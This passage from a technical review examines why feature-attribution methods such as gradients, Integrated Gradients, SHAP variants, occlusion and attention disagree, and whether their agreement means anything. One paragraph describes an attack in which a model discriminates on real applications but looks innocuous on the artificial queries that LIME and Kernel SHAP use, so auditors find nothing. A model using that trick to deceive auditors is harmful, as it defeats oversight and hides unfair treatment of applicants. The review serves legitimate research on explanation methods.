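Changing the baseline subtracts the same constant from every score for $X_2$. The old and new scores for $X_2$ therefore correlate perfectly across inputs, even where the rankings within an input have reversed. Koenen and Wright found this pattern when they repeated the COMPAS comparison. The methods ranked the features of individual defendants differently, but their scores for any one feature correlated highly across defendants, except for those from the plain gradient methods. Krishna and colleagues mostly used measures that compare rankings within one prediction, and such measures count this kind of shift as disagreement.

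Developers can change the baseline without noticing. They usually rescale features before training, because networks learn more easily from numbers of similar size. For example, gradient times input compares a 40-year-old with a newborn if age enters the model in years, but with someone of average age if the developer has first subtracted the average.

Koenen and Wright measured this effect in a second simulation with 12 equally strong features and 200 repetitions. For each feature, they correlated the scores with the true effects across 1,000 test cases. When they z-scored the features (subtracted the average and divided by the standard deviation), most methods did well and agreed with each other. When they left the features unscaled, or divided them by their largest absolute value, the methods with a baseline of zero became less accurate and less stable, especially for non-linear effects.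 Setting the baseline to the average fixed this problem for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

Categorical features such as the applicant's city raise the same problem. Label encoding assigns each city a number, which imposes an order the cities don't have and makes zero an arbitrary reference point. One-hot encoding gives each city its own column of 0s and 1s. Methods with a baseline of zero did worse with label encoding than with one-hot encoding.

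The plain gradient methods estimated contributions badly under every kind of scaling, and for categorical features their scores correlated negatively with the true effects. Koenen and Wright then set a different task, which was to find the 10 features out of 20 that affected the outcome. On linear effects and categorical features, the gradient was nearly perfect. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with a single average baseline did clearly worse, because they give a score near 0 to an important feature whose value is at its average. One version of DeepSHAP was the most reliable overall. A method can therefore fail one test and do well on another with the same kind of data, because the tests measure different things.

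Koenen and Wright conclude that the methods disagree mainly because they use different baselines. But the design of their simulations made this conclusion likely, because the features were independent and their effects were additive, as the researchers acknowledge. In such a model, each feature's contribution is the same whatever the values of the other features, so Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value must all agree once they share a baseline.

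The methods no longer agree when features interact. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). The output is 0 if either feature is missing and 1 if both are present. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$, and occlusion gives 1 to each. The methods can still be said to answer different questions, since Integrated Gradients raises both features together and the Shapley value switches them on one at a time. But it is hard to imagine an applicant who wants to know one of these and not the other, so this description of the conflict, though correct, doesn't help the user resolve it.

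### Eight methods as linear approximations

Han and colleagues offer a more general account. They prove that eight methods all do the same thing, which is to approximate the model $f$ with a linear model $g$ near the input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is a random perturbation of the input. Its distribution determines the neighbourhood, the set of inputs on which $g$ should match $f$. The loss $\ell$ is the squared difference either between the outputs of $f$ and $g$ or between their derivatives. The coefficients of $g^*$ are the scores. The eighth method, C-LIME, is a version of LIME that adds noise to continuous features instead of hiding them.

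| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss compares | Scores if $f$ is linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Added noise, shrinking to nothing | Derivatives | $w_i$ |
| SmoothGrad | Added noise | Derivatives | $w_i$ |
| C-LIME | Added noise | Outputs | $w_i$ |
| Gradient times input | Whole input scaled by a factor near 1 | Derivatives | $w_i x_i$ |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | Derivatives | $w_i x_i$ |
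| LIME | Random features set to zero, mostly few | Outputs | $w_i x_i$ |
| Kernel SHAP | Random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs | $w_i x_i$ |
| Occlusion | One feature set to zero | Outputs | $w_i x_i$ |

For SmoothGrad, minimising the loss means finding the coefficients $w$ with the smallest average squared distance from the gradients at the noisy inputs. The average of a set of vectors minimises this distance, so $w$ is the average gradient at the noisy inputs, which is what SmoothGrad computes. For Integrated Gradients, the perturbation multiplies the whole input by a factor $\xi$ between 0 and 1. Differentiating $f(\xi x_0)$ with respect to $\xi$ brings out a factor of $x_0$, so the minimum is $x_0$ times the average gradient between zero and the input, which is the formula for Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero.

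In the bank's model, the gradient approximates the function in a tiny region around three years, where the function is flat. Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) approximates it over the range from zero to three years.

No linear model can fit both regions, and Han and colleagues turn this into what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve across all inputs. If an explanation is accurate on one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ on another. To prove this, they take the input where the explanation's error is largest, which must be at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. They then draw a new neighbourhood that stretches from $x_0$ to that input.

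Between 0 and 3 years in the job, the best straight line is off by at most 1/3. The gradient corresponds to a flat line at 1, which is off by 1 at zero years. Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) corresponds to a line that rises by 1/3 a year, which is off by 2/3 at one year. Both errors exceed 1/3, as the theorem requires.

The theorem rules out any one explanation being best for every neighbourhood, so anyone who recommends a method has to say which inputs the explanation should describe. But it guarantees only one bad input, which may lie far from any real applicant, so it doesn't show that a method fails on inputs a user would care about. If the model is linear, $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero and the theorem rules out nothing.

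### Which pairs should agree

The last column of the table implies that if a model is close to linear, the methods that return $w_i$ should give similar scores, and so should the methods that return $w_i x_i$. Han and colleagues checked this by explaining 100 predictions of a network with three hidden layers, which estimated life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, using World Health Organization data. The methods formed two clusters. The gradient and SmoothGrad were in one, and LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were in the other. Han and colleagues found the same clusters on data from 9,871 applications for home equity credit.

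The networks in these tests were nearly linear, which made the prediction easy to confirm. On the credit data they classified 75% of test cases correctly, against 74% for a logistic regression. More complicated models are a harder test. The framework does explain the two pairs that agreed in Krishna and colleagues' experiments, since SmoothGrad becomes the gradient, and Integrated Gradients becomes gradient times input, as the neighbourhood shrinks. But the table would also group Integrated Gradients with LIME, which doesn't fit Krishna and colleagues' results on news text. Two methods that give the same attributions for linear models can give different ones when the model is strongly non-linear.

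Several popular methods don't fit the framework. Han and colleagues exclude DeepLIFT and LRP because these depend on how the network is built as well as on the function it computes, so two networks that return identical outputs for every input can receive different scores. They also exclude Grad-CAM and two older methods that pass signals backwards, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, because their scores can be independent of the model. Methods that drop the signs of derivatives fail because they can't recover a negative weight.

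These exclusions limit the different-questions view. If Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT conflict, they may be measuring different aspects of the model's behaviour, or DeepLIFT may be reflecting a detail of how the model is built that has no effect on any output. Koenen and Wright observe that the two methods often behave alike in practice, but when they don't, the user can't assume that both are right.

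Han and colleagues propose a rule called model recovery for choosing among the methods that do fit. If the model is linear, some setting of the method's noise should make the explanation identical to the model. For continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input also pass if the user leaves out the multiplication by the input. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion are suitable only for features with two values, because on a continuous scale they can miss how the output varies between the feature being absent and present. For example, if the output is $\sin(w x)$ and $w x$ equals $\pi$, the output is 0 with or without the feature, even though it varies in between. For counts with more than two values, such as the number of guarantors, none of the eight methods qualifies.

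Koenen and Wright start from the same linear model but demand the opposite. They say an ideal method returns scores proportional to $w_i x_i$, and they call plain gradients unsuitable for measuring local effects. The two papers therefore agree on every weight in the model but reject each other's preferred methods. Neither standard is wrong, because they serve different purposes. Under Koenen and Wright's standard, an explanation divides one output among the features, while under the other it is a copy of the model that people can use to predict new outputs. A user has to decide which she needs before the rule can help her.

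Han and colleagues also show that this decision affects which explanation methods do best in tests. When they replaced features with zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were best at identifying unimportant features. When they added noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad were best.

### Two Shapley values for one prediction

Users can also get conflicting explanations from what looks like a single method. When a program computes $v(S)$ for a Shapley value, it can fill in the hidden features, $\bar{S}$, in two ways:

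$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Suppose the known feature is an applicant's age, 22. The marginal version takes the hidden features from all applicants, so it may combine her age with thirty years of employment. The conditional version takes them only from applicants of about her age. The two versions agree if the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one, so "SHAP" can refer to either.

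*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) works out the difference between marginal and conditional scores for linear models. For $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the point (1, 1, 1), with every feature averaging 0, the marginal scores are the weights times the values, 1, 2 and 3, however the features are related. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.8, knowing $x_2$ helps predict $x_3$, so the conditional version gives $x_2$ part of $x_3$'s credit, and the scores become 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

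The conditional version can even give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) give an example in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. The model returns $y^2$ and ignores $x$. In nearly all the data, $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2, but in one very rare case both are 5. The output for this case is 25 and the average output is about 2.5, which leaves 22.5 to divide. Since $x$ is 5 only in this case, knowing $x$ is enough to infer that $y = 5$, so whichever feature is added first gets all 22.5. The Shapley value averages over both orders and gives each feature 11.25. The marginal version gives $x$ a score of 0.

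They saw the same effect on medical data. Their linear model of diabetes progression used only three of ten features, but the conditional version gave scores to the other seven. They point out that an auditor who sees such a score might wrongly conclude that the model uses a forbidden feature. Shapley proved that only one way of dividing earnings satisfies certain fairness conditions, and users of SHAP often cite this result. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the result applies only once someone has chosen $v$, and that different choices give very different scores.

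Chen and colleagues think it can be useful that conditional scores give credit to features a model doesn't use, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider a fault. They used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to train a linear model to predict which of 25,535 people would die within five years. Body mass index was not an input, but it received a conditional score because it correlates with features that were. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional scores could likewise reveal when a lender's model excludes a protected characteristic but uses correlated features in its place. An auditor would have reason to worry about such a model, but would be wrong to say that it takes the characteristic as an input.

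They conclude that neither version is better in general, because marginal values are true to the model and conditional values are true to the data. To show that marginal values are true to the model, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by both versions, and replaced up to ten features, in ranked order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result follows from the formula, since a feature's marginal score in a linear model is exactly the change produced by replacing that feature with its average.

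Their second case supports the conditional version. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 of the genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they gave credit to causal genes that the lasso had dropped in favour of correlated ones. But an elastic net, which they also fitted, spread its weights over correlated genes by itself. Scientists who want to learn about genes can therefore change the model instead of switching to conditional values.

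*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an ongoing debate about when to use marginal and when to use conditional Shapley values. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional values, warns that marginal values can mislead when features depend strongly on one another, because the model's output for an implausible combination of feature values has little practical meaning. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that marginal values put too much weight on the algebra of the model and too little on the statistics of the data. Both objections matter more to someone studying the world than to someone checking what the model does.

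*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds another version, based on how the hidden features would respond if someone changed the known ones. If two features correlate only because something else causes both, changing one doesn't affect the other, and the result equals the marginal value. The result equals the conditional value when the features influence each other. The same model and the same correlation can therefore produce different scores, depending on what causes the correlation.

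### What to put in place of a hidden patch

Perturbation-based methods for images hide parts of an image and replace them with something else. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied how much the choice of replacement matters. Their network marks flooded areas in satellite radar images by classifying each pixel as water or background. They used a single form of occlusion throughout and varied the size and shape of the patches and what they were filled with.

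Larger patches received higher scores because hiding more of the image changes the prediction more. They also covered different things at once. For example, a large square over a narrow river hides the banks too, so the score can't show whether the river or the banks mattered.

The replacement had a stronger effect, since it could reverse the sign of the scores. In one group of images, with wide rivers and other large areas of water, replacing patches with the average value of the background made the water count in favour of the network's prediction and the background against it. Shuffling the pixels inside each patch did the opposite. Water appears dark in radar images, so filling a patch of dry land with the darkest value in the image makes it look flooded. With this replacement, scores were positive almost everywhere and higher for the background than for the water.

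With only two classes, no replacement is neutral, because the network will treat whatever hides the water as evidence for water or for background. Shuffling the pixels tests the effect of their arrangement, so the highest scores fell along the shorelines.

Even so, some of the explanations seem to have been wrong. Schlegel and Hänsch removed the highest-scoring regions first and measured how well the network still found the flood. When the scores had been computed with the darkest value as the replacement, the network's performance barely changed until they reached the water, which suggests that it did not rely on the highest-ranked regions. No replacement generally gave more faithful explanations than the others. The test itself also has to replace the regions it removes. They first tried random noise, but it made the network detect water everywhere, so they settled on replacing water with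 average background and background with average water.

The choice of replacement, patch or baseline may matter as much as the method. Schlegel and Hänsch cite a 2025 benchmark by Pihlgren and Främling in which the explanations depended more on how the image was divided and sampled than on the formula for computing the scores.

### Sampling error and approximation error

An infinitely fast computer would eliminate sampling error but none of these differences. In the bank's example, SHAP compares the applicant equally with (0, 0) and (4, 0). If a program draws 100 comparisons at random from these two instead of using both, the score for years in the job will typically be off by about 0.05. With 10,000 draws, it will be off by about 0.005. The guarantor's score is exactly 0.5, so years in the job will rank first in some runs and second in others. But more draws will not move the job's score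 to 0, as the gradient gives, or to 1, as Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) gives.

Han and colleagues used 1,000 perturbations per explanation, enough for the scores to settle, so sampling explains little of the gap between their clusters. Krishna and colleagues had also taken enough samples for their scores to settle. Schlegel and Hänsch repeated their random replacements and averaged the results. The averages for patches from other images and for values drawn from the surroundings approached those for the background average, because most random patches are background. The results for pixel shuffling still followed a different pattern.

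Correlated features make the separation harder, because correlation both increases the difference between marginal and conditional values and makes estimates of the conditional values noisier. When Chen and colleagues repeated their conditional estimates 20 times, the results didn't vary for independent features, but they settled more slowly as the correlation increased.

More samples don't help if the program draws them from the wrong distribution. As *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes, the conditional distribution is usually unknown, so programs have to approximate it. Chen and colleagues assumed that the features follow a normal distribution. Sundararajan and Najmi used the training data directly, which fails when features are continuous. Hardly any two patients have exactly the same blood pressure, so a single measurement can identify one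 patient. If every measurement does so, all the features get equal scores, whatever the model. Sundararajan and Najmi also tried matching patients whose values were close, but the scores depended on how close the values had to be, and they found no clear way to choose that limit. Two programs that approximate the distribution differently can therefore disagree even if both are meant to compute the same conditional value. The model and the true distribution determine that value, so when the programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

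## Is agreement between methods evidence that they are right?

Researchers have often judged a new attribution method by how closely its rankings match those of an established one, even when the two compute different quantities. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) calls this practice "agreement as evaluation" and traces it to a dispute over attention weights in language models.

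### The dispute over attention

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions. The network produces a hidden state for every word, gives each state an attention weight, and bases its prediction on the weighted sum. Many researchers had presented these weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights were faithful explanations, they should correlate with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

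To check the correlation, they ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by leave-one-out, which is occlusion applied to words. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of words that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. If two explanations of a loan decision order four pairs of features the same way and two pairs differently, tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

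The average tau ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and the gradient, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and leave-one-out, depending on the dataset and class. The gradient and leave-one-out generally agreed better with each other than with attention. Attention and the gradient agreed more in a simpler network that processes each word without looking at its neighbours, with an average tau of 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM's hidden states cause the difference. Each state can carry information from the whole text, so a large weight on the state for "waste" isn't necessarily a large weight on the word itself.

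They then changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. In one negative film review, the network had put much of its attention on "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. For many texts, a search found weights that were almost as different from the originals as possible but changed the output by no more than 0.01. Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in them are enough to determine the diagnosis.

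Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention together with all its others, whereas Jain and Wallace inserted new weights by hand for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same result, and finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

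They proposed four tests. In one, they replaced the attention weights with equal weights. On news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.960. The network hardly needed attention for that task, so shuffling the weights could prove little. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. In another test, they trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. For patients without diabetes, the attention varied so much between these networks that the altered weights looked less remarkable.

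Next, they trained a second network to match the first one's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. They found such networks for all four datasets they tried, but the search through individual texts had considerably exaggerated how easily attention can change. Finally, they gave the weights to a simple network that processed each word separately, to test whether the weights helped it classify the texts. The table gives its F1 scores on two sets of hospital records and two sets of film reviews.

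| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most on three datasets, and the adversary's weights were usually poor guides. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention carries real information about which words matter. But the test measures whether the weights pick out words that help predict the label, and the BiLSTM may have relied on other words. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that the adversaries should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention.

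Later experiments suggest that how much a model's attention can change without changing its predictions depends on the task and the training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries with different attention for question answering and for inference between sentences, and failed. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that adversarial attention was harder to obtain when an additional training objective tied the network's hidden states more closely to the words.

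Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone would use attention to explain predictions. Most participants in the dispute wanted to tell a developer which words mattered most for a prediction, and gradient-based methods, LRP and occlusion are designed to do that. These methods cover the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one intermediate step, after information from different words has already mixed. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients. If gradients are good enough to be the standard, the developer could use them directly, which takes one backward pass.

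That is a good reason to prefer methods designed for the question, but it doesn't establish that their results are correct. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse any one method and acknowledge that some are unreliable. They also think attention is worth studying for its role in the network and may be useful to other users. In one experiment they cite, attention trained on human guidance helped people finish a task faster.

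In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still considered the dispute unsettled and described attention as at best a partial attribution. *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) treats ordinary attention maps as unreliable and adds a penalty during training to control where attention goes. Other researchers now test attention by intervening on the model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that inspecting the weights alone cannot establish what causes a prediction. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that early studies mostly used classifiers. Its experiments on text-generating models redirect 16% to 24% of the attention and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

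*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines scores as faithful if they predict the effects of a specified set of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and if training prepared the model for the altered states those interventions create. By this definition, a method can be faithful even if its scores don't match those of any other method.

### Do established methods pass the same test?

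After 2019, several researchers promoted new methods by showing that they agreed with established ones. In a 2020 paper cited by Neely and colleagues, Mohankumar and colleagues modified a BiLSTM and presented a higher correlation between its attention and Integrated Gradients as an improvement. But agreement with an established method is a good standard only if there is reason to trust that method, and Neely and colleagues wanted to know how well the established methods agree with one another.

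They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP, Deep-SHAP and attention. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate Shapley values by averaging Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, respectively, over several baselines. DistilBERT has several attention layers, so for that model they used attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers into one score per token.

They trained a BiLSTM and a DistilBERT model on each of five datasets, three times each with different random starting values. SST-2 and IMDb contain single texts that are positive or negative about a film. The other three datasets contain pairs of texts. In SNLI and MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in Quora, whether two questions mean the same thing. The researchers explained the models' predictions on 500 test examples from each dataset and computed Kendall's tau over all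 the tokens.

| Average Kendall's tau | BiLSTM | DistilBERT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the five methods | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Between the methods and attention | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The averages leave out two pairs, Integrated Gradients with Grad-SHAP and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP, because the methods in each pair use nearly the same algorithm. Including them would raise the overall average among the methods from 0.27 to 0.34. Even within these pairs, tau was only 0.39 to 0.60 on DistilBERT, compared with 0.58 to 0.97 on the BiLSTM. The remaining eight pairs aren't independent comparisons, because each compares LIME with a method from one of these two families, or a method from one family with a method from the other.

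Neely and colleagues report that the methods agreed less on pairs of texts than on single texts. This holds for the BiLSTM, where the five methods had an average tau of 0.66 on the film reviews and 0.27 on the pairs, but not for DistilBERT, where the averages were 0.10 and 0.11. So the BiLSTM's fairly high overall average comes mostly from the film reviews, an easy task in which a few strongly positive or negative words tend to decide the answer.

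On DistilBERT, attention agreed better with the five methods than those methods did with one another. Anyone who rejects attention because of its low correlations would therefore have to reject the other methods too. The BiLSTM results are weaker evidence about attention, because replacing it with equal weights changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test, these networks didn't need attention, so it could explain little about them.

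### What follows from a low correlation?

Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using agreement to evaluate methods. This kind of evaluation assumes that there is an ideal ranking of features by importance, and that a method is better the more closely it matches this ranking. Nobody has observed the ideal ranking, so researchers have to use an established method as the standard instead. Neely and colleagues argue that no method has proved good enough for this. A method's performance depends on the model, the task and the test, and every method they compared has known weaknesses.

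They also doubt that there is only one ideal ranking. A ranking captures a small part of what a model does, so several different rankings could be equally faithful. People can't single out one ranking either. If two words together make one sentence contradict another, it is hard to say which word is more important. When several rankings are equally good, two good methods can disagree, so a low correlation between them is no reason to reject either.

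An advocate of agreement could reply that there may be one correct ranking and that most methods are bad at finding it. Neely and colleagues recognise that, if so, their results would imply that at most one method comes close to the ideal. They prefer to drop the assumption of a single ideal, but low correlations alone are compatible with either view.

If there is a single correct order, disagreement between two methods limits how accurate both can be. Whenever they put a pair of words in opposite orders, one of them has that pair wrong. With a tau of 0.11, they disagree on about 44.5% of all pairs, so at least one method must get about 22% or more of all pairs wrong. We can't tell which method that is from the disagreement alone.

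Most of those errors might not matter to a user. Suppose only five of a text's 100 words affect the prediction, and two methods rank these five in the same order, above all the others. If the methods order the remaining 95 words at random, tau will average about 0.10, because only 485 of the 4,950 pairs include an important word. A tau as low as DistilBERT's is therefore compatible with complete agreement about the words that matter, at least in long texts. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged this weakness. They replied that random ordering should lower every correlation equally, yet the gradient and leave-one-out still agreed better with each other than with attention. That reply supports their comparison, but it doesn't establish how high a correlation needs to be, a threshold they call subjective.

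Neely and colleagues still see uses for rank correlation. It is a reasonable score when researchers have constructed the correct ranking themselves. It can also show whether methods with similar theories behave similarly in practice. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, but their average tau was only 0.28, so users can't treat them as interchangeable. Neely and colleagues recommend judging quality with the diagnostic tests that Atanasova and colleagues proposed in 2020.

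### When is agreement evidence?

Agreement between two methods would be strong evidence if their errors were independent. Suppose each method correctly names the most important of ten features 70% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over the other nine. If the errors are independent, the two methods will agree on the right feature in 49% of cases and on the same wrong feature in 1%, so they will be right in 98% of the cases where they agree. If they always make the same errors, they will agree in every case but be right in only 70%, the same as either method alone.

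Attribution methods have many components in common, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. For the bank's applicant with three years in her job, the gradient and gradient times input would both score the job at 0, even though it had helped her. Neely and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment by Camburu and colleagues in which LIME and SHAP both tended to rank a word that had contributed nothing as the most important.

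Someone can even make LIME and Kernel SHAP fail together deliberately. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack, devised by Slack and colleagues, that exploits the fact that both methods query the model on artificial inputs that look unlike real data. A lender could build a model that discriminates on real applications but not on artificial ones. LIME and Kernel SHAP would then both attribute its decisions to innocuous features, and an auditor who compared the two would find nothing suspicious.

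Agreement also doesn't guarantee that people will benefit from an explanation. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks on which attention correlates well with measures of feature importance, and tested whether attention maps increased people's trust in and reliance on the model. They concluded that attention still could not serve as an explanation. Trust and faithfulness are different, so the attention weights may still have been accurate.

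### Training models so that methods agree

Instead of asking what agreement proves, some researchers have tried to produce it. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, train the model itself so that two methods explain it similarly. A network normally learns by reducing a loss that measures its prediction errors. They add a term for disagreement:

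$$L = (1 - \lambda)\, L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{consensus}}$$

The consensus term falls as the two explanations' scores and rankings become more correlated. The developer chooses the weight $\lambda$ according to how much accuracy they are willing to give up for agreement.

The researchers chose the gradient and Integrated Gradients as the two methods, and trained networks with three hidden layers on three tabular datasets with six or seven features. With $\lambda = 0.5$ on Californian housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96% on new cases. Methods not used in training also agreed more. For SmoothGrad and LIME, the share rose from 56%, barely above chance, to 79%. On electricity data, the correlation between LIME and the other methods rose, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The networks remained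 more accurate than linear models on all three datasets.

If a function is linear, its gradient at a point equals its average gradient along a line, so Schwarzschild and colleagues suspected that their training made the networks more linear, and they found that it did. But when they made other networks similarly linear by penalising large weights, agreement hardly improved. Based on Han and colleagues' account of the methods, one possible reason is that the two methods can rank features differently even if the model is perfectly linear.

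They then checked whether the methods had come to agree only because the explanations had become meaningless. They added random columns to the data and counted how often at least one appeared among an explanation's top five features. For LIME on the electricity data, consensus training reduced this from 11.8% of explanations to 9.1%. Random rankings would have included such a column over 98% of the time. For SmoothGrad on the bank marketing data, consensus training reduced it from 43.1% to less than 1%.

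So the methods could still identify features that the network had no reason to use. But they might agree on a wrong ranking of the features that it did use, and this test wouldn't detect it. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth for the scores and that consensus doesn't by itself make a model more interpretable. They value consensus because the choice of method then matters less to people who depend on the explanation.

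Consensus training also replaces the model, so if a bank's existing model turned down an applicant, agreement about the new model doesn't explain that decision. The attack on LIME and Kernel SHAP shows that people can design a model to produce reassuring explanations, so agreement that a developer has trained for is weaker evidence than agreement that arises without such training.

### Averaging the explanations

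It is simpler to leave the model alone and average the methods' scores. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite three papers from 2019 to 2021 that combine explanations in various ways, and report that the combinations are more stable or agree better with other explanations. An average should be more stable, because random errors partly cancel. If $m$ methods share an error $b$ and each also has an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of their average is

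$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

Combining more methods reduces the error specific to each method but not the error they share. If all the methods are wrong in the same way, the combined explanation can become very stable without getting any closer to the truth.

Averaging is harder to justify when the methods measure different things. For the bank's applicant, the gradient measures the benefit of another year in her job and gives it a score of 0. Integrated Gradients measures the benefit she has already had from the job and can give it a score of 1. Even if both scores are right, their average, 0.5, is wrong as a measure of either benefit.

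### Finding regions where methods agree

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) try to remove the causes of disagreement. They attribute disagreement among methods that hide features to differences in how the methods treat interactions between features and in whether they use marginal or conditional values. GRANITE therefore divides the data into regions where interactions or correlations are as weak as possible and computes explanations separately for each region.

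Their example is the model $f(x) = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$, where $x_1$ averages 0 and $x_2$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The table shows the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ when both equal 1. A feature's pure effect is what it adds when revealed before all the others. Its full effect, which is the same as occlusion, is what it adds when revealed last.

| | $x_1$, all data | $x_2$, all data | $x_1$, region $x_2 = 1$ | $x_2$, region $x_2 = 1$ |
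|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure effect | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Full effect | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In the region where $x_2$ is 1, the product $3x_1x_2$ equals $3x_1$, and all three methods agree. Correlation causes a similar disagreement over $x_4$, which tends to be high when $x_3$ is high and so gets extra credit from conditional values. Splitting the data by $x_3$ also removes this disagreement, because $x_3$ is constant within each region.

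GRANITE finds the regions by growing a decision tree. It tries many ways of splitting the data in two, recomputes both explanations within each part, and keeps the split that leaves the least total disagreement. It repeats this in each part until the tree reaches a set depth or the parts become too small. Finally, it undoes splits that helped little.

Herbinger and colleagues applied GRANITE to hourly bicycle rentals from 2011 and 2012, with ten features describing the time and the weather. It split the data mainly by whether it was a working day. Rentals peaked in the rush hours on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so a single description of how the hour affects rentals would be misleading. The next table shows the disagreement that remained on test data, as a share of the disagreement without regions. The ranges cover gradient-boosted trees, a neural network and a random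 forest.

| Disagreement between | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full and pure effects | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Conditional and marginal effects | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |

A tree of depth 3 has up to eight regions, which a person can still read through. If effects change gradually, many more regions may be necessary, and Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that the result is then harder to interpret.

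This is a better use of agreement than averaging, because the model stays the same and the scores agree for an identifiable reason. But they agree partly because they now measure something different. In the example, the Shapley value of $x_2$ drops from 1.5 to 0 once GRANITE compares the case only with others in which $x_2$ is also 1. $x_2$ still matters, because the effect of $x_1$ would be reversed for a case with $x_2 = -1$. That information is now in the definition of the region, and a user who reads only the scores will miss it.

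The methods can also agree and still be wrong. They all run the same model on partly artificial inputs, so if the model behaves oddly on those inputs, every method can make the same error. GRANITE would not detect that error, because it measures only the differences between the methods' results. Choosing regions with weaker correlations should make the inputs more realistic, but GRANITE does not separately test whether they are realistic enough.

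### A check for substantive disagreement

Sarpong and Commey, in their survey of July 2026, propose that researchers investigate a disagreement before drawing conclusions from it. Their check has four steps:

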